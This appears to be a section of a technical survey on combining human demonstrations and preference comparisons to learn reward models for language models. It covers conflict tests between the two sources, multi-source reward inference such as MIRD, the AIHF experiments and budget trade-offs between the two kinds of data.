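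Developers can also estimate reliability from agreement between raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating the true preference for each pair and estimating how often each rater reports it correctly. Its reliability score is meant to avoid penalizing raters who were given ambiguous pairs. However, raters who share a bias will agree with each other and look reliable. Measuring demonstrators' consistency would require several of them to answer the same prompt, which is expensive.

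Some recent methods learn the coefficients together with the reward. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make a rater's coefficient depend on information about the rater, such as age or expertise:

$$\beta(u)=\psi_0(u)+\gamma\cdot\psi(u)$$

Here *u* is the information about the rater, ψ<sub>0</sub> and ψ are known functions, and γ is a list of weights to learn. The method needs the fixed term ψ<sub>0</sub> to distinguish β from the reward scale. The coefficient β can be negative for a rater who tends to choose the worse answer.

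Fitting either the reward or the coefficients is a convex problem when the other is fixed, but fitting both at once is not. The algorithm therefore alternates between small steps on each, and it is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close to the true values. It also produces confidence intervals for the rewards, so a system can choose the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimated reward.

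*Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate noise level for each group of raters with similar values. Both methods use only comparisons, but the idea extends to fitting demonstrations and comparisons jointly. A developer could fix the raters' coefficient at 1 and learn the demonstrators' coefficient, β<sub>D</sub>, as long as the demonstration likelihood keeps its denominator. Without the denominator, as in DemPref, the fit can improve without limit as β<sub>D</sub> grows.

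Adaptive methods change the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives more weight to an objective if its gradient is large and helps the other objectives. *JudgePanel* (2026) raises the weight of a reward component that is below its target and lowers it more cautiously once the component exceeds the target. In its experiments, adaptive weights worked better than fixed ones. STAGE gives more weight to whichever preference scores are currently low.

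These methods balance several rewards, and applying them to demonstrations and comparisons could give more weight to the less reliable source. A source may have a high loss because the model hasn't learned from it yet or because the people who supplied it gave noisy data, and a rule that favours the source with the higher loss would give it more weight in either case. MAXRIGHT, the alternating method of Fernando and colleagues, reduces this risk by measuring how far each loss is above its own minimum, so noise that no model could predict doesn't lead to more training on that source.

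## When demonstrators and raters imply different rewards

All the weighting schemes so far assume that demonstrators and raters follow the same reward. Suppose instead that experts answer a prompt with A in 90 of 100 demonstrations and B in the other 10, while raters prefer A to B in 30 of 100 comparisons. The reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, and λ and both rationality coefficients are 1.

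Demonstrators and raters together chose A in 120 of 200 cases, so the joint fit gives A a probability of 60% and puts its reward 0.41 above B's. This estimate describes neither group, because the demonstrators' choices imply a gap of 2.20 in A's favour and the raters' choices imply a gap of 0.85 in B's favour. The pooled estimate still looks precise, with a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.69 that excludes both groups' values. Skalse and colleagues proved that a second source can reduce ambiguity about the reward, but their proof covers only sources that reflect the same reward.

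### Detecting the conflict

A likelihood-ratio test compares the shared fit with a separate fit for each group. Let ℓ<sub>D</sub>(*p*) and ℓ<sub>C</sub>(*p*) be the log-likelihoods of the demonstrations and the comparisons if each choice favours A with probability *p*. The test statistic is

$$2\big[\ell_D(0.9)+\ell_C(0.3)-\ell_D(0.6)-\ell_C(0.6)\big]=2\,(-93.6+134.6)=82$$

The separate fits use two probabilities instead of one, so the test has one degree of freedom. If both groups followed the same reward, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Even ten observations of each kind, in the same proportions, would give 8.2.

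Different rationality coefficients can explain why demonstrators and raters prefer the same option at different rates. If raters had preferred A 60% of the time, a coefficient 5.4 times as large for demonstrators would have fitted both groups exactly. But the coefficients can't explain opposite preferences, because βΔ has the same sign as the reward gap Δ for any positive β. The best fit with a shared reward matches the demonstrators and treats the raters as guessing, which still leaves a statistic of 16.5.

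The test treats every choice as independent, so it overstates the evidence if five raters made all 100 comparisons. Language-model datasets rarely contain 100 answers to one prompt. A developer can instead test a feature that applies across many prompts, such as answer length, by giving it one weight in the demonstrators' reward and another in the raters'. If separate weights fit the data much better than a shared one, the demonstrations and comparisons imply different weights for that feature.

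### Four causes

Demonstrations and comparisons can imply different rewards when they come from different people with different aims. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes and three language models to imitate 50 well-known authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the writers chose the AI excerpt for quality in about 26% of trials and the general readers in about 57%. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which are the squares of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt.) If a developer took demonstrations from the writers and comparisons from the general readers, the demonstrations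 would imply a reward that favours the human excerpts, while the comparisons would imply one that favours the AI excerpts.

Demonstrators sometimes can't do what they would prefer, as with Enduro and Breakout in Atari. *Llama 2* (2023) includes an early report of this problem for language models. Meta's researchers collected 27,540 demonstrations, then compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the model they had fine-tuned. The samples were often competitive with the human answers, so the researchers moved their annotation effort towards comparisons. They argue that the best annotators' writing ability limits a model that learns from demonstrations, while people can still judge answers they couldn't write. The check was small and informal, and the paper gives no win rate.

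Chakrabarty and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because the same people wrote and judged excerpts. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the writers chose the AI excerpt over the human one in 58% of trials for quality and 74% for faithfulness to the author's style. They never judged their own excerpts, but as a group they preferred the AI excerpts to the ones they had written.

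Other studies compare model text with text from people who were not writing training data. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people with a psychology background and three language models answered 101 Reddit requests for support. Raters gave the human answers an average empathy score of 3.71 and the models' answers 4.14 to 4.20. Expert raters in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) also scored model answers above top-voted Reddit replies. They flagged the model answers as AI-generated far more often than the Reddit replies, so the preference can't be due to their failing to recognize AI text.

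Raters may also prefer a model's text for its length or style. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 people made 495 judgments. They preferred the model's article for clarity in 62% of cases, and for completeness and persuasiveness almost as often. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had revised, mainly for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

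Neither result proves a bias, since clarity is a real merit in an explanation. The same difficulty arises in professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in 44 occupations compare models' work with that of other professionals. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work for correctness and layout and to avoid excess verbosity raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Better presentation probably contributed to that gain, but the correctness checks may have too.

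The conflict can come from a wrong model of either group. For example, the demonstration likelihood includes a reference policy, which represents what people write out of habit. If that policy favours A by 21 to 1 instead of giving both answers equal probability, demonstrators who write A 90% of the time have a reward gap of log 9 − log 21 = −0.85. This equals the raters' gap, so the conflict disappears. The gap is negative because the demonstrators wrote A less often than habit alone would predict.

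The comparisons can be misleading too. Meta's researchers left out every safety comparison in which the rater chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because they believed people would also prefer the safer response. A reward fitted to the remaining pairs reflects this filtering as well as the raters' choices, so any disagreement with demonstrations may come from the filtering rather than the raters.

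### Demonstration contrasts when raters prefer the model

Demonstration contrasts assume that the human text is better, so they conflict with the judgments of raters who prefer model text. Suppose raters check a sample of contrasts and prefer the policy's response 62% of the time. Label smoothing with ε = 0.62 would then fit a reward 0.49 lower for the demonstration than for the policy's response, and the contrasts would train the model to move away from the demonstrations.

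The preference is not universal. In GDPval, the best model won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, so the experts preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time. Those models date from 2025, and the balance may have shifted. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) supplemented human ratings with an automated judge, which preferred human replies throughout the conversations. Ratings of the model's replies fell as the conversations went on, while ratings of the human replies held steady. Raters who see only one reply would miss that decline.

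### Telling the causes apart

The likelihood-ratio test doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement, but a developer can investigate it by asking the demonstrators to rate the disputed pairs. If they still prefer A, they probably want something different from the raters. If they prefer B, either they could not produce the answer they like best, or its style sways them as it does the raters. To test for the effect of style, an editor can give both answers the same length and format before people judge them again.

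The writing experiment amounts to a swap of this kind. The writers preferred human text to the prompted models' text, which suggests that their aims differed from those of the general readers. They then preferred the fine-tuned model's text to human text, which suggests that their own excerpts fell short of what they wanted. A single project can therefore have both problems, depending on which model's text is compared with the human text.

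Errors in the choice model are harder to find. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, no candidate reward fitted the demonstrations of people with an extreme optimism bias, and a developer would see from such a poor fit that something was wrong. But their simulations of extremely short-sighted people showed that the model can be wrong even when the fit within each source is good.

### What the usual responses do

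The table applies the main responses to the example with 90% and 30%.

| Response | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Pool the data with equal weight | 60% |
| Halve the demonstration weight | 50% |
| Two-stage pipeline, λ = 1 | 79% |
| Two-stage pipeline, λ = 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Let the comparisons override | 30% |
| Filter the demonstrations, then pool | 27% |
| Fit separate rewards | 90% and 30% |
| Keep a broad belief | 30% to 90% |

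Reweighting moves the estimate between the two groups without making it fit both. A ranks higher if *w* is above one half and B ranks higher if it is below, so the developer decides the outcome by choosing the weight. Li and colleagues report that their joint fit helps most when one source is smaller or of lower quality. But a source can be small or noisy without favouring the opposite answer, and nothing in their objective would reveal that the two sources favour opposite answers.

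The final policy can favor the demonstrators' choice even when the reward is fitted to comparisons alone. In the two-stage pipeline, SFT gives A odds of 9 to 1, and reinforcement learning multiplies these by exp(−0.85/λ), so the policy still favors A if λ is above 0.39. A developer may have set λ only to keep training stable, without realizing that it also determines whether the policy favors the demonstrators' choice or the raters'.

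Letting the comparisons override the demonstrations makes sense if the demonstrators lacked skill, but it discards the better evidence if the raters were swayed by style. A developer also still has to rely on demonstrations for responses that nobody has compared.

Filtering demonstrations is risky when the filter is learned from the comparisons. A reward fitted to the raters' choices scores B above A, so filtering with it would remove all 90 demonstrations of A and keep the 10 of B. The pooled data would then favour A in 30 of 110 cases, and the two sources would seem to agree. Filtering by an independent standard of quality is safer. Meta's researchers replaced millions of demonstrations from public datasets with fewer, better ones from their own vendors, and saw notable improvements. They also found that demonstrations from different vendors could lead to markedly different models.

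Learning a separate reward from each source keeps the disagreement visible. Meta's researchers did this for two kinds of comparison, helpfulness and safety, training a reward model on each with some data from the other. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The researchers knew in advance whether each comparison concerned helpfulness or safety, but a developer working with demonstrations and comparisons often doesn't know why the rewards differ and still has to choose how the policy should act.

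### Keeping a broad belief

Bayesian methods usually combine several sources by multiplying their likelihoods. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) do this for demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and commands to stop, treating them all as evidence about one shared reward. Because each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, loss weights don't have to be set by hand. But if one of the likelihoods is wrong, multiplying them can produce a confident belief in a reward that nobody holds, as in the pooled interval above.

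*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proposes becoming less certain about the reward when sources conflict. In its opening example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have wanted to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one method of inferring her reward gives a confident but wrong answer, and the data don't show which.

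Their method starts from two rewards already learned from different sources, each a weighted sum of features. It returns a probability distribution over rewards for a system that can act now and ask for more information later. Such a system should avoid irreversible steps while the rewards disagree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four *desiderata*, or desirable properties, for the distribution:

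- **Independent errors.** It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other, because each input may be wrong about different features.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** It should include compromises between the inputs. Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Each is best under some trade-off between her words and her habits, so an assistant should ask before booking.
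- **Informativeness.** Where both inputs lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should too. If both make a household robot use soap, it shouldn't need to ask about soap.
- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two inputs recommend should be about equally likely, even if one input uses much larger numbers.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines the behaviour that the two input rewards produce instead of averaging their weights. To draw one reward from its distribution over rewards, it picks a random share *b* between 0 and 1. It then simulates a set of trajectories, each of which follows the first input reward with probability *b* and the second otherwise, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward to the whole set. Repeating these steps builds up the distribution.

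In the worked example, a share *b* of the simulated choices follows the demonstrators and the rest follow the raters, so the fitted reward gives A a probability of 0.3 + 0.6*b*. With the distribution for *b* that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used in their experiments, about 61% of the probability falls on rewards that favour A and 39% on rewards that favour B. The average probability of A is still 60%, as in the pooled fit, but a system can detect that the ranking is in doubt and ask about it.

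Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that acting on any reward in MIRD's distribution earns at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two inputs, if the system plans with the same noise level as the simulation. This guarantee offers little protection when both inputs are bad. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates trajectories from every feature-by-feature mixture of the inputs. The table compares MIRD and MIRD-IF with two simpler methods. "Gaussian" means a bell curve centred on the average of the two inputs' weights.

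| Method | Independent errors | Intermediate trade-offs | Informativeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards | No | No | If the inputs agree on all behaviour | No |
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | For each feature on which behaviour agrees | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every mixture agrees on all behaviour | Yes |

No method has all four properties in full, because caution conflicts with informativeness. For example, an agent in a toy kitchen can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. One input values cake at 3, toast at 0 and pasta at 1. The other swaps the values of cake and toast. Neither input would lead the agent to make pasta, so an agent that relies on their agreement makes dough and then waits. But if the first input is wrong about cake and the second about toast, pasta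 is the best choice and the agent should keep the flour. The agent kept the flour under methods that allow for independent errors, and made dough under methods that met the stronger standard of informativeness. The right choice depends on how likely it is that both inputs are wrong.

In another test, one input rewarded only cake and the other only toast, and the researchers varied the size of the cake reward. The larger reward overwhelmed the smaller one least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF, although agents using them sometimes did nothing. All the tests used the same small kitchen, with known rules and a few features. Each draw from the distribution requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which would take far too much compute for a language model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that an imitation-trained policy could replace one of the input rewards, which would suit demonstrations,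 but they did not test this.

### Should the raters decide?

The main argument for letting raters decide is that judging is often easier than doing. GDPval's tasks took professionals an average of seven hours, while grading a comparison took more than an hour on average. The writers' preference for the fine-tuned model shows that experts can recognize work they prefer to their own group's. Comparing was also easier than demonstrating on Ghosal and colleagues' slippery grid, though they designed it that way.

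However, raters may not notice what an expert has put into a demonstration. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons that 28 experts and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. The lay judges mostly cited flow, organization and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The experiment has the same design as the 2025 study and also used 28 writers, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

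The general readers in the 2025 study also agreed with one another about quality barely more than chance would predict, with an agreement of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The writers' agreement was 0.41. The writers disliked recognizable AI text partly because of its clichés, but the general readers did not penalize such text. A reward fitted to the general readers' choices would therefore probably do little to discourage clichés that the writers had avoided.

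In these results, who provides the evidence matters more than whether it comes from writing or judging. Expert raters and expert demonstrators agreed about the prompted models, and the experts changed their preference when a better alternative appeared. This supports giving comparisons priority over demonstrations when the raters know the task as well as the demonstrators do and have time to examine the work. When lay raters judge quickly, a reversal is a better reason to bring in experts than to discard the demonstrations. However, expert judgment is expensive and not decisive. GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

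## What the language-model experiments show

AIHF is the joint method that updates the reward and the policy in turn. In its main language-model experiments, the demonstrations came from other models rather than experts, which matters when interpreting the results.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested AIHF on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*. The paper also appears under the title *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, and its conference version is *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), so the three titles do not represent independent studies.

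### A small model with few comparisons

The experiment with the smaller model, Pythia-1B, used data from Anthropic-HH. AIHF and the two-stage pipeline each used 10,000 demonstrations. A separate reward model, Beaver-7B, scored the responses of the finished policies. With 5,000 preference comparisons, AIHF scored 1.17 and the pipeline 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90.

These scores have no natural unit. If Beaver's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a response that scores 0.46 higher than another would win 61% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.29 higher would win 57%.

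Doubling the comparisons from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the pipeline's score by 0.19 but AIHF's by only 0.02. AIHF's smaller gain would make sense if the demonstrations already provided much of the information in the extra comparisons. AIHF also did better with 5,000 comparisons than the pipeline did with 10,000. Results from two dataset sizes can't show whether the pipeline would eventually match AIHF with more comparisons.

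AIHF reduces human work by less than it seems to, because each of its 10,000 demonstrations was the preferred response from an Anthropic-HH pair that a rater had judged. With 5,000 comparisons added, AIHF used 15,000 judgments but left out the rejected response from 10,000 of the pairs. A developer could instead keep both responses in every pair and train the pipeline's reward model on all 15,000. The pipeline improved when its comparisons increased from 5,000 to 10,000, which suggests that the additional pairs would help, though perhaps not enough to reach 1.17.

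The scores are also uncertain because the judge, Beaver, is a learned reward model and may share errors with the learned rewards that AIHF and the pipeline optimize. If Beaver and the optimized reward both overvalue long answers, for example, the policy that writes longer answers will score higher even if its answers are no better.

Li and colleagues also report gains from AIHF on film reviews from IMDb and on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Standard MuJoCo tasks have a known reward, so scoring them doesn't require a learned judge. But results on these tasks are weak evidence of how well the method learns from people's judgments of text.

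### What each source adds to the reward model

RewardBench tests the reward model directly, without any effect from the policy's training. Zeng, Viano and colleagues repeat AIHF's RewardBench results in their 2026 tutorial. The tutorial shares five authors with the AIHF paper, so it isn't an independent replication, but it explains how the reward models were trained. Both started from an SFT-trained Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. One learned only from UltraFeedback comparisons, while the other also learned from demonstration contrasts, which paired UltraChat responses with responses from the base model.

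The missing condition is a reward model that learns only from demonstrations. Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained one from a Mistral SFT model with UltraChat data. Their results after the first round come closest to the tutorial's set-up. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of the three reward models ranked correctly.

| RewardBench category | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations alone | Both |
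|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 83.4 | 94.4 |
| Hard chat | 56.6 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Safety | 63.7 | 50.2 | 64.0 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 81.7 | 76.8 |
| Average | 71.15 | 68.45 | 72.63 |

(The chat score for both sources follows from the average and the other three scores.)

Adding demonstrations to the comparisons raised the average by 1.5 points. Reasoning improved by 7.5 points, while the other categories changed by about a point or less. Demonstrations alone scored even higher on reasoning. The combined model beat the better single-source model only on safety, by 0.3 points. It had the highest average because it avoided the low reasoning score of comparisons alone and the low chat and safety scores of demonstrations alone.

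This reading is tentative because the middle column comes from a different paper, whose training setup may have differed in other ways. The combined model also trained on more pairs than the comparison-only model. Replacing those additional pairs with the same number of comparisons might have raised the average just as much, especially if the comparisons had covered reasoning.

The tutorial also tested the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. This reward ranked 51.2% of pairs correctly on average, close to guessing. A developer who wants a reusable reward therefore has a reason to train a separate reward model, whether the data are demonstrations, preference comparisons, or both.

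### Seven billion parameters and a very small weight

Li and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B policies with UltraChat demonstrations and UltraFeedback comparisons. AIHF averaged 64.75 on six benchmarks, and DPO averaged 63.19. The benchmarks cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics, so they don't measure which answers people prefer. A 9.4-point gain on one benchmark would account for the whole difference in the average.

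AIHF's policy also learned from newly generated responses, while DPO used only a fixed set of pairs. PPO was rated higher than DPO on Anthropic-HH, which suggests that new responses can help even without demonstrations. Training two policies with AIHF's procedure, one on the combined reward and the other on the reward from comparisons alone, would isolate the effect of demonstrations.

Another baseline, labelled RLHF, is the publicly available chat model Zephyr-7B-β. RLHF usually means reinforcement learning on a reward fitted to human comparisons, but Li and colleagues do not explain how Zephyr's developers trained it, and the tutorial mentions only that they used UltraFeedback. Differences in data, training time or algorithm could therefore explain any gap between Zephyr and AIHF, so the comparison doesn't show how AIHF would perform against a matched two-stage pipeline.

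Direct AIHF, which adds a weighted SFT term to the DPO loss, looks like a cleaner test because it generates no new responses. Li and colleagues tried three values of the demonstration weight *w* between 0.01 and 0.0001. The average score rose as *w* fell, from 63.46 to 63.80 and then to 64.28.

The best result, 1.09 points above DPO, came from the smallest weight. But at *w* = 0 the demonstration term disappears and the objective becomes DPO. If the DPO baseline used otherwise identical training, the score must rise as *w* approaches zero and then drop by about a point at zero.

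That is possible, but the demonstration term is very weak at this weight. With λ = 0.1, DPO initially multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by 0.05. The demonstration term multiplies the corresponding gradient by 0.0001, 0.2% as much. Even when the preferred response leads by 4 in implicit reward, DPO's factor is 0.0018, and the demonstration term's is still only about 6% of that. Counting every observation equally would require a *w* of 3.4, which is 34,000 times the weight used.

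A weak but persistent push towards the demonstrations might still limit forgetting. The runs may also have differed in some other detail of training, or the gap may be noise. Choosing the best of three weights by their benchmark scores also tends to inflate the result. Repeating a run at *w* = 0 several times with the same code and settings would help separate these explanations. The sweep shows only that larger weights gave lower scores within the range tested.

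### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied whether a developer with limited money should collect demonstrations, comparisons or some of each. They worked independently of the AIHF team, whose results don't answer this question. They trained models first with SFT and then with DPO, on a total of 100 to 20,000 examples per task. Demonstrations made up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of each total.

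The four tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the researchers checked the results on smaller models from the same families. For each task, the demonstrations and comparisons either both came from people or both came from language models, so a difference between human and machine data could not explain the results. The researchers used different prompts for SFT and DPO because reusing prompts had lowered performance in early tests.

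The table brings these results together with AIHF's.

| Source | Conditions | Combined sources compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Under about 1,000 examples in total | Demonstrations alone | Worse |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Larger budgets, with more comparisons than demonstrations | Either source alone | Usually better |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Mathematics, up to a tenth of the budget on demonstrations | Comparisons alone | 15–20% better |
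| Raghavendra and colleagues | Mathematics, best mixture | Demonstrations alone | Slightly better |
| Li and colleagues | Reward model, reasoning | Comparisons alone | 7.5 points better |
| Li and colleagues | Reward model, chat and safety | Comparisons alone | Within 1 point |
| Li and colleagues | Reward model, hard chat | Comparisons alone | 1.2 points worse |

The proportion of demonstrations sometimes mattered more than the total number of examples. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 examples of which a quarter were demonstrations worked about as well as training on 20,000 of which three quarters were. Raghavendra and colleagues don't make clear how many examples are needed before mixing helps. Their abstract gives a figure of around 1,000, while their conclusion describes the benefit for budgets above 10,000.

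Training on comparisons alone worked poorly. Small models improved little or not at all on any task, and larger ones needed a lot of data to improve at summarizing and following instructions. Mathematics was the hardest case, and Raghavendra and colleagues call this a *cold-start problem*.

To find the cause, the researchers read 50 of the Llama model's answers to mathematics problems. The training examples reasoned step by step in a set format, but the untrained model often gave a bare answer even when the instructions asked for steps. DPO on 10,000 comparisons produced some step-by-step reasoning but did not teach the model the format. Replacing a tenth of the comparisons with demonstrations fixed the format and greatly improved accuracy.

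Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that the reference policy causes the problem. DPO discourages large changes from that policy, and a model that rarely shows its steps would have to change a lot to start showing them. Lowering λ weakened this effect and helped slightly. The DPO loss may also contribute, since it can fall without making a worked solution any more likely.

A model can learn to reason without demonstrations if it generates its own attempts and a program checks them. The tutorial's example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone but mixed languages in its answers. DeepSeek-R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training in later stages to improve its writing. The demonstrations helped the model produce answers in the right form, which is different from teaching it which answers are better.

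### What the examples cost

Counting examples treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. When Raghavendra and colleagues created their mathematics data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They summarize these human estimates as a demonstration-to-comparison cost ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, although the figures give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1.

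They then recalculated the results for mathematics and instruction following, assuming that a demonstration cost between one-fifth and ten times as much as a comparison. At most of these prices, the best use of a larger budget was to buy some demonstrations and spend most of the rest on comparisons. Spending a larger share on demonstrations for SFT worked better when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

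The human estimates probably understate the cost of expert demonstrations. Based on GDPval's timings for professional work, a demonstration would cost up to seven times as much as a comparison at a similar hourly wage. That would strengthen the case for buying only a few demonstrations, and it would also make choosing the wrong ones more expensive.

These experiments support using both kinds of data, but they don't test a joint objective, because the demonstrations are used only for SFT and not to fit a reward. Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of data but not its quality, so their results don't show whether 500 excellent demonstrations are more useful than 5,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

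### A fairer test

A test of whether demonstrations improve the reward has to separate that effect from their effect on the starting policy. It also has to give every method the same human budget. Suppose a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, and the budget would buy 10,000 comparisons. Five groups would then cover the main possibilities:

| Group | Demonstrations | Comparisons | SFT on demonstrations? | Demonstrations used to fit the reward? |
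|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0 | 10,000 | No | No |
| Demonstrations only | 5,000 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Two-stage pipeline | 2,500 | 5,000 | Yes | No |
| Reward only | 2,500 | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| Joint | 2,500 | 5,000 | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the joint group with the two-stage pipeline would measure what demonstrations add to the reward, and comparing it with the reward-only group would measure what they add through SFT. If the comparisons-only group did best, the developer should have spent the demonstration money on raters.

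All five groups should start from the same model, one that can follow instructions but has not seen these demonstrations. Otherwise the comparisons-only group would benefit from demonstrations too, as the DPO baseline did in the UltraChat experiment. In the joint group, SFT and the reward model should use separate halves of the demonstrations, because the reward model can learn little from a demonstration that the reference policy already reproduces.

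The researchers should collect new answers from people as demonstrations and count the full cost of producing them. Reusing the preferred response from a comparison as a demonstration would leave out the cost of the judgment that selected it. For a sixth group, the researchers could replace the demonstrations in the reward model's loss with ordinary text or with unselected responses from the starting model. If this group did as well as the joint group, the benefit would come from steadier training rather than from the expert's choices. Yang and colleagues' results with ordinary web pages and books show why this check is necessary.

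Every group also needs the same policy optimizer, the same number of newly generated responses and the same total computing time. Equal computing time matters because a joint method updates the reward and policy repeatedly. Researchers should tune the KL coefficient λ separately for each group, because it plays a different role in the pipeline than in a joint fit. Each group should get the same number of tuning trials, on prompts that the final test doesn't use. The values tried for *w* should include zero.

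People who supplied none of the training data should judge the final responses, without knowing which group produced them. Researchers need about 780 independent judgments per pair of groups to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the joint group with the other four in the table would take about 3,100 judgments. These should cover responses from at least three training runs per group, since the earlier reruns of text-loss reward models showed how much results can vary between runs.

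Raghavendra and colleagues found that the best mixture changes with the budget, so the experiment would need more than one budget and quality level. Testing three budgets with expert or lay demonstrators and expert or lay raters would take 12 versions of the experiment and about 37,000 final judgments, which would cost about $25,000 at $0.67 each. Expert judges would cost far more, so researchers could use lay judges for the full set and ask experts to check the comparisons between the joint method and the pipeline.
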